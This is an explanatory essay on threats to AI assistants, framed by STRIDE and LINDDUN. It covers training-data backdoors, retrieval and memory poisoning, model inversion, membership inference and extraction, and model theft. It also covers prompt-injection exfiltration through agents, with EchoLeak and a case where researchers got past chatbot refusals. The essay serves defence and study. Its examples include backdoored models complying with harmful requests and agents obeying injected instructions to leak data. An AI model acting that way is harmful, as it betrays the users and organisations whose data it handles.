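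The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, while 100 were too few. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, less than one-twentieth the share.

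The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model on examples of the behaviour they want. The team implanted a backdoor at this stage that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor's success rate.

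Publishing 250 web pages takes little work, but Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed them. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

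The behaviours were also simple, and Anthropic, whose researchers took part, calls them "low-stakes". Teaching a model to leak files only when it works for a certain company might take more documents, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that size alone does not protect a model from poisoning, but it does not show that an outsider could implant a useful backdoor in a commercial model.

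### One document in a retrieval store

A poisoned document in a retrieval store succeeds only if the search selects it and the model then relies on it over the other passages. Korn (2026) measured both steps in *Architecture Matters*, using 921 factual questions and about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, Korn planted one document with a wrong answer, and the correct answer was also available.

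One version of the document stated the wrong answer in the style of an encyclopedia. The other repeated the question to ensure that the search would select the document, and described the correct answer as outdated. Korn tried both on four kinds of application, all running GPT-5-mini. The table shows how often each application adopted the wrong answer. It includes only questions that the application answered correctly without the planted document and for which that document reached the model.

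| Application | Plain false statement | False statement that discredits other sources |
|---|---|---|
| One search, ten passages, one answer | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| An agent that can search again | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| A debate between ten agents, one per passage | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| A model that writes code to examine about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even without poison, so its results are hard to interpret.

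When the search selected a false statement that contained no instruction, the statement misled the basic application about half the time. The search selected it for only 61.5% of the questions, so the overall rate was 30.7%. Letting the model look for more evidence helped a great deal. The application that examined 2,600 passages did best against the harder attack, but Korn's experiment cannot show whether this was because it reasoned better or because the genuine passages outnumbered the planted one.

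These rates may be higher for a company's own documents. GPT-5-mini probably learned many of the correct answers in training, since they come from Wikipedia, but it was not trained on the company's contract with the printer supplier. The folder may also contain only one document on the subject, in which case searching again would not help.

### Memories planted in one conversation and used in another

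*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on memory in which the attacker controls only a document that the user shares. It divides the attack into three stages: the document must get the system to save a false memory, the application must retrieve that memory in a later conversation, and the model must act on it.

The researchers paired documents with false memories in 700 combinations and used an automated search to find wording that worked across many of them. They tested six models. When a model could write to memory through a tool, attempts to plant false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs succeeded 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 64.2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For memories designed to cause an action later, such as uploading files to an outside address, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%.

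The application retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time when the later conversation was related to it, and at most 18% of the time when it wasn't. Once the memory was in the context, models acted on it in 60% to 89% of related agent tasks. All three stages together succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of related agent tasks, depending on the model.

The researchers also tried the attack on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They had chosen attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so the result shows that the weakness exists in real products but not how often a new attack would succeed. Earlier success rates need similar caution. MINJA reportedly planted its content more than 95% of the time, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points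 out that MINJA's inventors mostly tested it in idealized or controlled settings.

Telling a model not to form memories from outside content helped some models much more than others. On Kimi K2.6, one automatically refined prompt cut the success rate of attacks that plant false preferences and beliefs from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attacker who adapted the wording to the new prompt brought it back up to 64.6%. Marking outside content as untrusted, with a strict reminder not to form memories from it, limited the adapted attack's success rate to 3.2% on Kimi K2.6 but left it at 67.4% on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

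The best-documented attempts on deployed products come from marketers. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many were embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Website owners can install ready-made software that adds such buttons.

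Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred in its own Copilot. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly. Microsoft's findings are compatible with this, because every case it found involved a legitimate business.

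The button puts the company's words into the user's own message, so a model trained to trust users more than web pages has no basis for distrusting those words. This attack fits STRIDE's spoofing category well.

### Tampering through a permitted channel

Most poisoning looks more like tampering, because a store that contains planted falsehoods has lost its integrity. OWASP likewise describes the manipulation of retrieval stores and agent memory as an integrity breach "through a conventional attack on the data at rest or in transit".

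OWASP's own example does not fit that description. A customer sends a support request containing a made-up return policy. A support agent saves a summary of the request in a store it shares with other agents, and they quote the false policy to other customers until someone removes the entry. Nobody breaks into the store or intercepts a message. Anyone may send a support request, and the agent has permission to save summaries.

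The usual defences of integrity would miss this, just as they would miss the supplier's email. Access control allows the write, and a checksum, a number computed from a file's contents, detects only later changes. Neither detects that the policy is false. Content can also be true but irrelevant, such as a genuine price list for another customer that someone has filed where the assistant will apply it to this one. A signed payment mandate has a similar weakness, since it can accurately record a choice that someone manipulated.

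Shostack's definition of tampering requires someone to modify data without authority, and here everyone seems to have had authority. One could reasonably argue that the attack is still tampering because the customer was entitled to ask about returns but not to decide the return policy. On that reading, the attack is also an elevation of privilege, because the customer gained power over company policy through the agent.

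The defender can also point out that integrity controls go beyond checksums. Provenance tracking records where content came from, and OWASP recommends storing the source, writer and time with every entry in an agent's memory. According to TechRadar, Forcepoint proposes also recording whether the user confirmed the entry, and holding back new entries that contradict old ones. With such records, ordinary code could refuse to save a sentence from a supplier's email as the employee's preference, or one from a customer's message as company policy. This would stop several of the attacks described above, so filing poisoning under tampering can lead a team to a useful defence.

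Provenance tracking is much less useful when the source has authority over the matter than when it has none. The printer supplier is the right source for its own delivery dates but may still give a false one. An employee who is allowed to edit the purchasing policy can enter the wrong figure, and the record will correctly name her as the author. In such cases, it helps to compare the claim with other evidence, as Korn's agent did when it searched again. This is closer to fact-checking than to security.

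The record of the original source can also be lost when the staff assistant summarises the supplier's email. Unless the software carries that source forward, it may list the assistant as the writer. OWASP concedes that it is still hard to tell legitimate updates from poisoning at scale, and suggests limiting who may write to which part of the memory so that a mistake does less damage.

The tampering label fits training-data poisoning even less well. An attacker could publish 250 pages on his own website and wait for a developer to collect them. He would have altered nothing that belonged to anyone else, and a provenance record would accurately list his site as one of a great many sources. Calling this tampering implies that his authority over his own pages does not extend to what the model learns from them.

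The label therefore covers most poisoning if "authority" includes authority over the content. But a team that takes the label to mean altered files will install checks that poisoned entries pass. It would do better to ask who is making the claim in each entry and whether that person has the authority to decide the matter.

### Delay and self-citation

An analyst using STRIDE per element will consider tampering with the memory, because the chart lists tampering as a threat to every data store. For the staff assistant, the analyst will miss the attack if they stop at the obvious, correct observation that only the application can write to the memory.

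The data flow diagram also leaves out time. It shows mail entering the application and notes coming out of the memory, but not that a note retrieved in May may repeat an email from March. An analyst who follows the March session through the diagram will see the email do no harm. In the May session, the assistant will appear to be acting on the employee's own preference. ATFAA, a proposed alternative to STRIDE, gives memory its own category.

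Testing can also miss poisoning. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* is a researcher's account of a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary, which examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Attacks that waited for a trigger, or that changed the agent's behaviour gradually, could pass tests that checked only individual steps. Backdoors in training data escape ordinary testing for a similar reason, since the model appears normal to a tester who doesn't know the trigger.

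An agent can make poisoned context even harder to discover by citing its own notes. Suppose the staff assistant reads in the printer supplier's summary that the contract allows a 5% price rise, and records this in a note in March. In April it approves an invoice on that basis and adds a note that it checked the amount against the contract terms. In May it finds two notes that agree, as would anyone investigating the payments. The April note looks like independent confirmation, even though it is based entirely on the March one.

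Yang and colleagues built their benchmark to track this. They place poison in a single tool result and follow it through later sessions, recording whether the agent retrieves the original entry (persistence) or a newer entry it wrote under the original's influence (propagation). All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, to varying degrees. Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete suspicious ones. This deals with persistence, but if the poison has propagated, deleting the March note leaves the April note in place.

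The later notes are also hard to detect, because no attacker wrote them. The experiment in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) had no attacker. After the initial step, the agent wrote every false record itself, based on what it had read. The store became 99% false without any injected text for a trained detector to recognise.

Correcting the original error late may not help much either. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models kept a running total over several steps, working each time from a compressed memory of the step before. One wrong subtotal planted at the start spoiled about seven out of eight steps on both models tested, whereas no steps went wrong without it. Correcting the error at the end recovered almost none of the lost accuracy in the longer chains. When the memory also kept the original figures, the models could correct themselves almost completely, but only while those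 figures fitted within the memory's size limit, which they no longer did by eight steps.

Provenance records also help with cleanup. If every note lists the notes and documents behind it, an investigator can trace the April note to the March one and delete both. OWASP also recommends keeping an uneditable log of every change to the memory. The company could use that log to restore the memory to its state before the supplier's summary arrived, though it would lose any legitimate notes the assistant had made since.

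## Model inversion and other ways of inferring sensitive data from a model

Suppose the company fine-tunes the staff assistant's model on five years of its own mail, so that the replies it drafts sound like the firm's. Every employee can now query a model that has learned from messages they had no permission to open. OWASP points out that once data is in a model, nobody can enforce the access rights that used to apply to it. A curious employee can ask permitted questions and draw conclusions from the answers, without hijacking the assistant or making it send files out through its tools.

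### Five attacks

Security writers discuss five attacks of this kind, which differ in what the attacker starts with and what he ends up knowing.

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker asks | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Access to the model, and often some facts about a person | Which hidden attribute or input best explains this output? | A likely attribute of the person, or features of the training data |
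| Membership inference | A complete record, and the model's scores for it | Was this record in the training data? | A probability that it was |
| Training-data extraction | The ability to prompt the model, and sometimes the opening of a document | What comes next? | Text from the training data |
| Attribute inference from text | Something a person wrote, and any capable model | How old is the author, and where does she live? | A guess about the author, who may not be in the training data |
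| Model theft | Many queries, or a way to reach the file of weights | What does the model answer to each of these inputs? | How to imitate the model, or an exact copy of it |

"Model inversion" is often used loosely for the third attack. OWASP uses the term narrowly, for attacks that repeatedly adjust an input until the model's confidence peaks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) applies it to any reconstruction of sensitive training data from what a model reveals, including memorised text. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) uses "inverting" to mean recovering the prompt from the response. Its method exactly recovered 79.5% of random prompts of up to ten tokens. A company that is told its model is vulnerable to inversion should find out which of these attacks the tester used, because the defences differ.

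### From a drug dose to a face

*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) credits Fredrikson and colleagues with the term. Their target, in 2014, was a linear regression that suggested a starting dose of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's background, medical history and genetic markers. According to *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022), the attacker had access to the model, the patient's dose and some rudimentary information about the dataset. He wanted a genetic marker $g$. With $x$ for what he already knew about the patient, the reasoning is in outline Bayes' rule:

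$$P(g \mid \text{dose}, x) \propto P(\text{dose} \mid g, x)\, P(g \mid x)$$

The attacker tries each possible marker, checks how close the model's suggested dose comes to the real one, allows for how common the marker is, and picks the most probable one.

A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart exploited the confidence scores that many classifiers return with their answers. Against a face-recognition model, an attacker can start with a blank image and repeatedly change it to raise the model's confidence score for a particular person. Their attack produced recognisable faces, though not necessarily copies of actual photographs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) warns that with deep neural networks, the attack may recover only a prototype that bears little resemblance to the real training images.

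Hiding a model's confidence scores makes inversion harder but doesn't prevent it. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that use only the label the model returns, as well as attacks that need its scores or parameters. It also reports that compressing some palm-recognition models to eight-bit integers accidentally protected them against one of the parameter-based attacks, because the attack no longer had a usable gradient.

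Face recognition is still a prominent benchmark for inversion in the narrow sense. The method doesn't transfer easily to language models, probably because they have no output labelled with a person's name whose confidence an attacker could maximise. Researchers studying language models have mostly tried either to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, a question Shokri and colleagues posed in 2017, or to extract the data itself. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce passages from its training data, including personal identifiers.

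### Text recovered from language models

The usual test for extraction is to give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran this test on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The model completed 0.74% of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, but only about 0.04% of 5,000 passages from entries written after training ended, so memorisation explains nearly all of the successes. When they asked for only ten more tokens, the rates were 7.54% for the training passages and 1.84% for the later ones. About a quarter of the successes on training passages in this shorter test could therefore be good guesses, which a study that tested only training passages would have counted as memorisation.

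An average of 0.74% is a poor guide to any one document. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and stresses how uneven memorisation is. Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. They found that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, in the sense that it gave those passages a higher probability than any newly written passage in the later book. For another book they found effectively no memorisation.

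Most of that 68.5% could not be extracted in practice. With 100,000 attempts, an attacker could expect to obtain 12.3% of the novel word for word. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore want "extractable" to mean that somebody could realistically extract the text. This sense is more useful to a security team, although a court deciding whether the model contains a copy of the book may care about the remaining 56% that an attacker is unlikely to obtain.

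Commercial chatbots add refusals and output filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run $2.44. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have learned it, and the extraction failed.

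These figures need some care because the researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the developers. All four models came out in the first half of 2025.

A famous novel also appears on the web in many copies, while a phone number may appear only once. The nearest evidence on personal data comes from the Enron emails, a company's internal emails that are now public. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports prompting GPT-J-6B, an older open model with those emails in its training data, with only an email header whose fields were blank. After 5,000 tries, the replies contained, on average, 374 different addresses that occur in the emails. The researchers checked every address against the data, because a model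 will nearly always write something that looks like an address where one would normally come next.

Fine-tuning on mail is closer to the staff assistant's case. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested LLaDA-8B, a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, after fine-tuning it on Enron mail. The best method recovered 6.33% of the email addresses in the training messages and 4.56% of the phone numbers. On messages the model had never seen, the same method recovered 0.11% and 0.05%, so lucky guesses explain very little of the result.

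*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that extraction increases sharply once a sensitive item has appeared often enough in the fine-tuning data. This threshold varies substantially between models, and between training runs, so a team can't look up a safe number of repetitions. In the company's mail, the printer supplier's bank details appear on every invoice, so they are much more exposed than a number somebody mentioned once.

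Models also repeat training text to people who aren't attacking them. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of three open models against their entire training data. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, as in an attack, between 0.14% and 0.52% of responses were at least 50 tokens long and copied in full from the training data. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, the share was at most 0.03%. With no prompt, or one common word, the models reproduced about as much as under attack, or more, in three of four comparisons. Most of that text was duplicated licences, code and templates, which do little harm if exposed.

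### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference can reveal sensitive information even though the attacker must already have the record. Suppose the company fine-tunes a model on complaints to its personnel department. A manager who has a copy of a draft complaint from an employee's computer could test whether the model was trained on it, and so learn that the employee had complained.

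The tests exploit a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text from its training data than to new text. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen member of the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) made the most computationally intensive attempt in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They used a method in which the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target resembles. They trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. When each model was trained on a suitable amount of text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. It reached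 0.797 for one model after ten passes through the same data.

Even with a good score, the attacker could still fail to extract the text. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be members, 713 were. The attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these.

An outsider can't train 128 copies of a commercial model for comparison, so most published tests need less computation. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of these tests on the OLMo 2 models, with members and non-members matched in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. Two tests reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest of the 18, compares how poorly the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary file compressor can shrink it.

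Earlier papers reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many took their members from before the model's training cutoff and their non-members from after it. A test can do well on such data by detecting mentions of recent events. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, cite work in which "blind" methods, which never query the model, did far better than the published tests on the same benchmarks. Shi and colleagues found that mismatched data could shift a test's AUC by up to 0.42.

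*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns each text into multiple-choice questions and reports an average AUC of 0.873 on six models, including GPT-4o. That would be a large advance, but ruling out another artefact would require showing that a guesser with no access to the model scores close to 0.5 on the same questions.

The low scores are less reassuring for a company that fine-tunes a model. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset, and repeated passes raised the scores in Hayes and colleagues' experiments. The attacker may also be able to use the public model that the company started from as a reference model. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) needs only that reference model and the probabilities the fine-tuned model assigns to each token. It concentrates on the tokens that the fine-tuned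 model gets wrong, because both models predict the easy ones well.

### What a positive result is worth

An AUC doesn't tell an attacker what to conclude about one person. Suppose he has 10,000 candidate records, of which 1% were in the training data, and a test that catches 5% of members and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of non-members. There are 100 members, and the test flags 5 of them. It also flags about 10 of the 9,900 non-members. A flagged record therefore has a probability of

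$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.01}{0.05 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.99} \approx 0.34$$

of being a member. The result has raised the probability from 1% to about 34%, and two flagged records in three are still false alarms. An attacker who had started out thinking membership as likely as not would now be 98% sure. A negative result is almost worthless, since it lowers the 1% only to 0.95%.

The ratio between the two rates determines how much a positive result changes the odds of membership. A positive result is 50 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, so it multiplies the odds by 50, from 1:99 to 50:99.

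Differential privacy puts a ceiling on that ratio. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are any two datasets that differ in one record. $S$ is any set of possible results, such as all the trained models on which the attacker's test would come out positive. $\Pr$ is the probability over the randomness in $M$, which developers usually supply by adding noise during training. $e$ is about 2.72. The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of a result, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. The inequality must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped.

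With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, a positive result can be at most 2.72 times as likely if the record was in the data as if it was not. The odds of 1 to 99 rise to at most 2.72 to 99, so the 1% probability becomes at most about 2.7%. The test in the example would be impossible for such a model, because a ratio of 50 requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least 3.9. The limit applies to every test, including any not yet invented, so it gives much stronger assurance than showing that 18 known tests do badly.

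The guarantee covers one record, however, and the limit weakens quickly if the same fact appears in several. If the unit is one email and ten emails contain the supplier's bank details, $e^{1}$ becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A developer can treat all of one person's mail as the unit, but this requires more noise and usually makes the model worse. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* reports that differential privacy could prevent Fredrikson's attack on the warfarin model, but that it might also make the suggested doses less effective and put patients at some risk.

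### Guessing about an author from her text

An attacker interested in one person may not need the training data. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023) explains that in older papers, attribute inference meant filling in the missing field of a partly known training record. Fredrikson did something close to this. With language models, the term more often means giving the model something a person wrote and asking for that person's likely attributes.

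*Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested this on real Reddit profiles. The models guessed attributes such as location, income and sex, and the best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of profiles as 520 and notes that people could already make these inferences, only more slowly. That slowness protected most people, because paying an investigator to read a stranger's everyday posts was rarely worth the money.

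Agents that can search the web can use a person's attributes to find their name. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited a well-known case in which researchers had re-identified people from film ratings that Netflix released without names. When given the least information per person, agents identified 79.2%, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used ordinary prose to re-identify pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision. Removing names from the company's mail before fine-tuning would therefore protect its correspondents less than the company might expect.

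### Copying the model

Model theft belongs with these attacks because it often uses the same permitted queries, although the attacker is after the model itself. OWASP distinguishes stealing the weights file, which gives an exact copy, from what it calls model exfiltration, in which the attacker collects many inputs and outputs and trains a new model to imitate them. The owner can lose intellectual property this way, and the thief can practise some attacks on the imitation without rate limits or monitoring. OWASP also cites Anthropic's February 2026 claim that competitors could use such copying to produce models without the original's protections against harmful content.

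Exfiltration is hard to stop because its sign is heavy use across a wide range of inputs, and a legitimate customer may use the model in the same way. A watermark is a hidden marker that lets the owner recognise a copy. It works better for a stolen model file than for an imitation trained on the model's outputs, because the attacker's queries may never include the inputs that reveal the watermark.

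### Information disclosure without a breach

Extraction and model theft easily fit Shostack's definition of information disclosure, since both expose something to a person with no right to see it. Membership inference fits if a probability counts as information. It should, because an employer who is 34% sure that somebody complained may already treat her differently. Analysts are likely to agree on this category because no other STRIDE category fits these attacks nearly as well. OWASP describes both leaks of sensitive training data and model exfiltration as breaches of confidentiality.

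It is less certain that an analyst will find this threat, because the data flow diagram of the staff assistant shows the application as it runs, and the model was trained on the five years of mail before that. The chart lists information disclosure as a threat to the model, since the model is a process, but the analyst may think only of the documents in the context. She is more likely to think of the old mail if the team draws the training data as a data store with a flow into the model.

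The category is least useful for choosing defences. As with the administrator who sells the payroll file, access checks and encryption do little, because nobody breaks into a data store and the company allows each of the employee's questions. A strict access check could block the employee from the model, but then he could not use the assistant.

OWASP recommends other measures, each of which helps against some of the attacks. Limiting the rate of queries slows down inversion, which can take thousands of queries. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 takes about a week. But membership inference against a known person may need only one query, and Ahmed and colleagues' Gemini run needed only 171 continuation requests. Hiding confidence scores removes the signal that many membership tests use, but doesn't stop a model from reciting an address. A filter can compare outputs with an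 index of the training data, though it may miss a short or paraphrased disclosure.

The measures that work regardless of the query are taken before deployment. The company can leave sensitive mail out of the training data, remove repeated items and train with differential privacy. A team will look for these measures if it takes "information disclosure" to include what the model has learned and who may query it, but not if it considers only who may open the data.

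### LINDDUN and people absent from the data

LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE developed at the Belgian university KU Leuven, divides privacy threats into finer categories than STRIDE does. It stands for linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. Detecting means working out that a person is involved in something without seeing their data, which is almost exactly membership inference. Re-identifying a forum user is identifying, building up a profile from scattered remarks is linking, and extracting personal data is data disclosure. STRIDE treats non-repudiation as a property to protect, but LINDDUN treats it as a threat, because someone who wrote a complaint may have good reason to want to deny writing it.

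LINDDUN's categories fit a model trained on personal data better than STRIDE's single one. They also point towards better defences, since "detecting" leads a team to hide whether somebody is in the data, which differential privacy does. But LINDDUN covers only people's privacy, which a competitor doesn't violate by copying the model or extracting a product design from it. The company would still need STRIDE for its trade secrets.

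Neither list makes clear how to treat someone who was never in the data. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) argues that a model can violate a person's privacy by correctly inferring something about them from other people's data. For example, the warfarin model had learned how genes relate to doses across many patients, so an attacker might infer the genetic marker of a patient who took no part in the study. Differential privacy would not protect this patient, because it limits how much any one person's record affects the model, and the patient has no record in the data.

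It makes no difference to the patient how the attacker learned about her genes. She had kept them private, and now someone with no right to know them does, which is close to Shostack's wording for information disclosure. On the other hand, a system can hardly expose information it never held. If every correct inference were a disclosure, a medical textbook would disclose a patient's genes whenever a reader used it to infer them from her prescription.

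A security team can use the comparison behind differential privacy to distinguish disclosure from profiling. If an attacker learns more about a person because her record was in the training data, the model has disclosed something, but if he would have learned just as much without it, he has used the model to profile her. Profiling can hurt her as badly, and protecting the training data won't prevent it. For example, an employee might ask the staff assistant to judge from a correspondent's emails whether she is seriously ill. He is allowed to read all of those emails, and the model needs no record of her. A team might think of this threat when considering linking under LINDDUN, but probably wouldn't when considering disclosure under STRIDE. *Beyond Memorization* found in 2023 that neither anonymising the text nor relying on the models' safety training to make them refuse was effective protection.

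## Data extraction through an agent's tools

If a company runs an agent that can fetch files and send them externally, an attacker can steal documents through the agent instead of inferring them from a model's weights. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the three capabilities that make this possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Models do not reliably tell an attacker's instructions from the user's, so hostile text can direct an agent with all three capabilities to retrieve private data and send it to the attacker, using only functions that the developers built on purpose.

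### Three permitted steps

The staff assistant has all three capabilities. Suppose the printer supplier's email contains an instruction to send him every quotation his competitors submitted last year. The assistant reads the email because the employee asked about it. It then searches company documents that the employee is allowed to open and emails the quotations to the supplier, whom the company writes to every week. The company permits each of these steps, so checking them one at a time would not reveal that the supplier had caused the assistant to take the quotations from the document store and send them to him.

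Removing any one capability prevents this theft, but a team may overlook some forms of external communication. Willison includes any tool that can request a web page, load an image or offer the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the stolen data. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's coding tool Antigravity. Text on a web page got the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and leak them by opening a malicious site in its built-in browser.

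Willison lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But vendors can only do this for their own products, and MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources. A single server can also have all the tools an attack needs. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish material in a pull request (a proposed code change).

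### The confused deputy

This kind of misuse had a name, the confused deputy, long before there were agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, in the same directory as a statistics file and the company's billing records. The compiler had permission to write to that directory to update the statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system checked that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

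Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output, but it couldn't tell the operating system which one it meant to use. A confused deputy is a program like this one, induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

Tymshare first let programs choose which authority they were acting under, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorize the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A user with no right to alter the billing records would have no capability for those records to give the compiler.

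Like the compiler, the staff assistant has permissions that the supplier lacks. When the assistant requests the quotations, the document store checks the assistant's permissions, not those of the person whose sentence prompted the request.

The comparison fails because an attacker can control more of what an agent does. The compiler's code was fixed, so the user could redirect its debugging output but could not make it do anything else. A programmer could also find the line that wrote the output and attach the right authority to it. An agent has no such line because its model chooses the tool calls, and the supplier's text can therefore determine the action as well as its target. David C treats the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. In his view, developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model.

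Hardy's tokens would still help if the application handed them out before the model read anything hostile. It could give the assistant one token to read the March purchase order and another to answer the employee, and the supplier's instruction would then fail, however persuasive it was. But the application would have to know in advance which document the assistant needed. The employee asked only whether the amount was right, and she uses an assistant partly so that she doesn't have to know which document to check.

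### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. Only people inside the organisation can use it. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal this material by sending a single email.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions that could pass for advice to the recipient, and Microsoft's filter for injected prompts missed it. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal material, and the model followed the email's instructions to pick out sensitive information from its context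 and put it in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, without a click, and the request delivered the information to the attacker.

Two more defences should have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot removed external links from its answers, and the browser would load images only from approved domains. The researchers bypassed both, using a Microsoft service on an approved domain to get around the image restriction.

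The attack crossed the company's outer boundary twice, as an incoming email and as an outgoing browser request. It also crossed a boundary within the context, which most diagrams would not show, when an outsider's text began to direct what the model did with internal material. This "LLM scope violation," as Ravia calls it, made Copilot a confused deputy. Ravia compares it to the misuse of a Unix setuid program, which runs with its owner's rights instead of those of the person who starts it.

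The data left when the application displayed an answer. On the staff assistant's diagram, this is the flow between the application and the employee, so a company that stopped the assistant from sending mail might still lose data this way.

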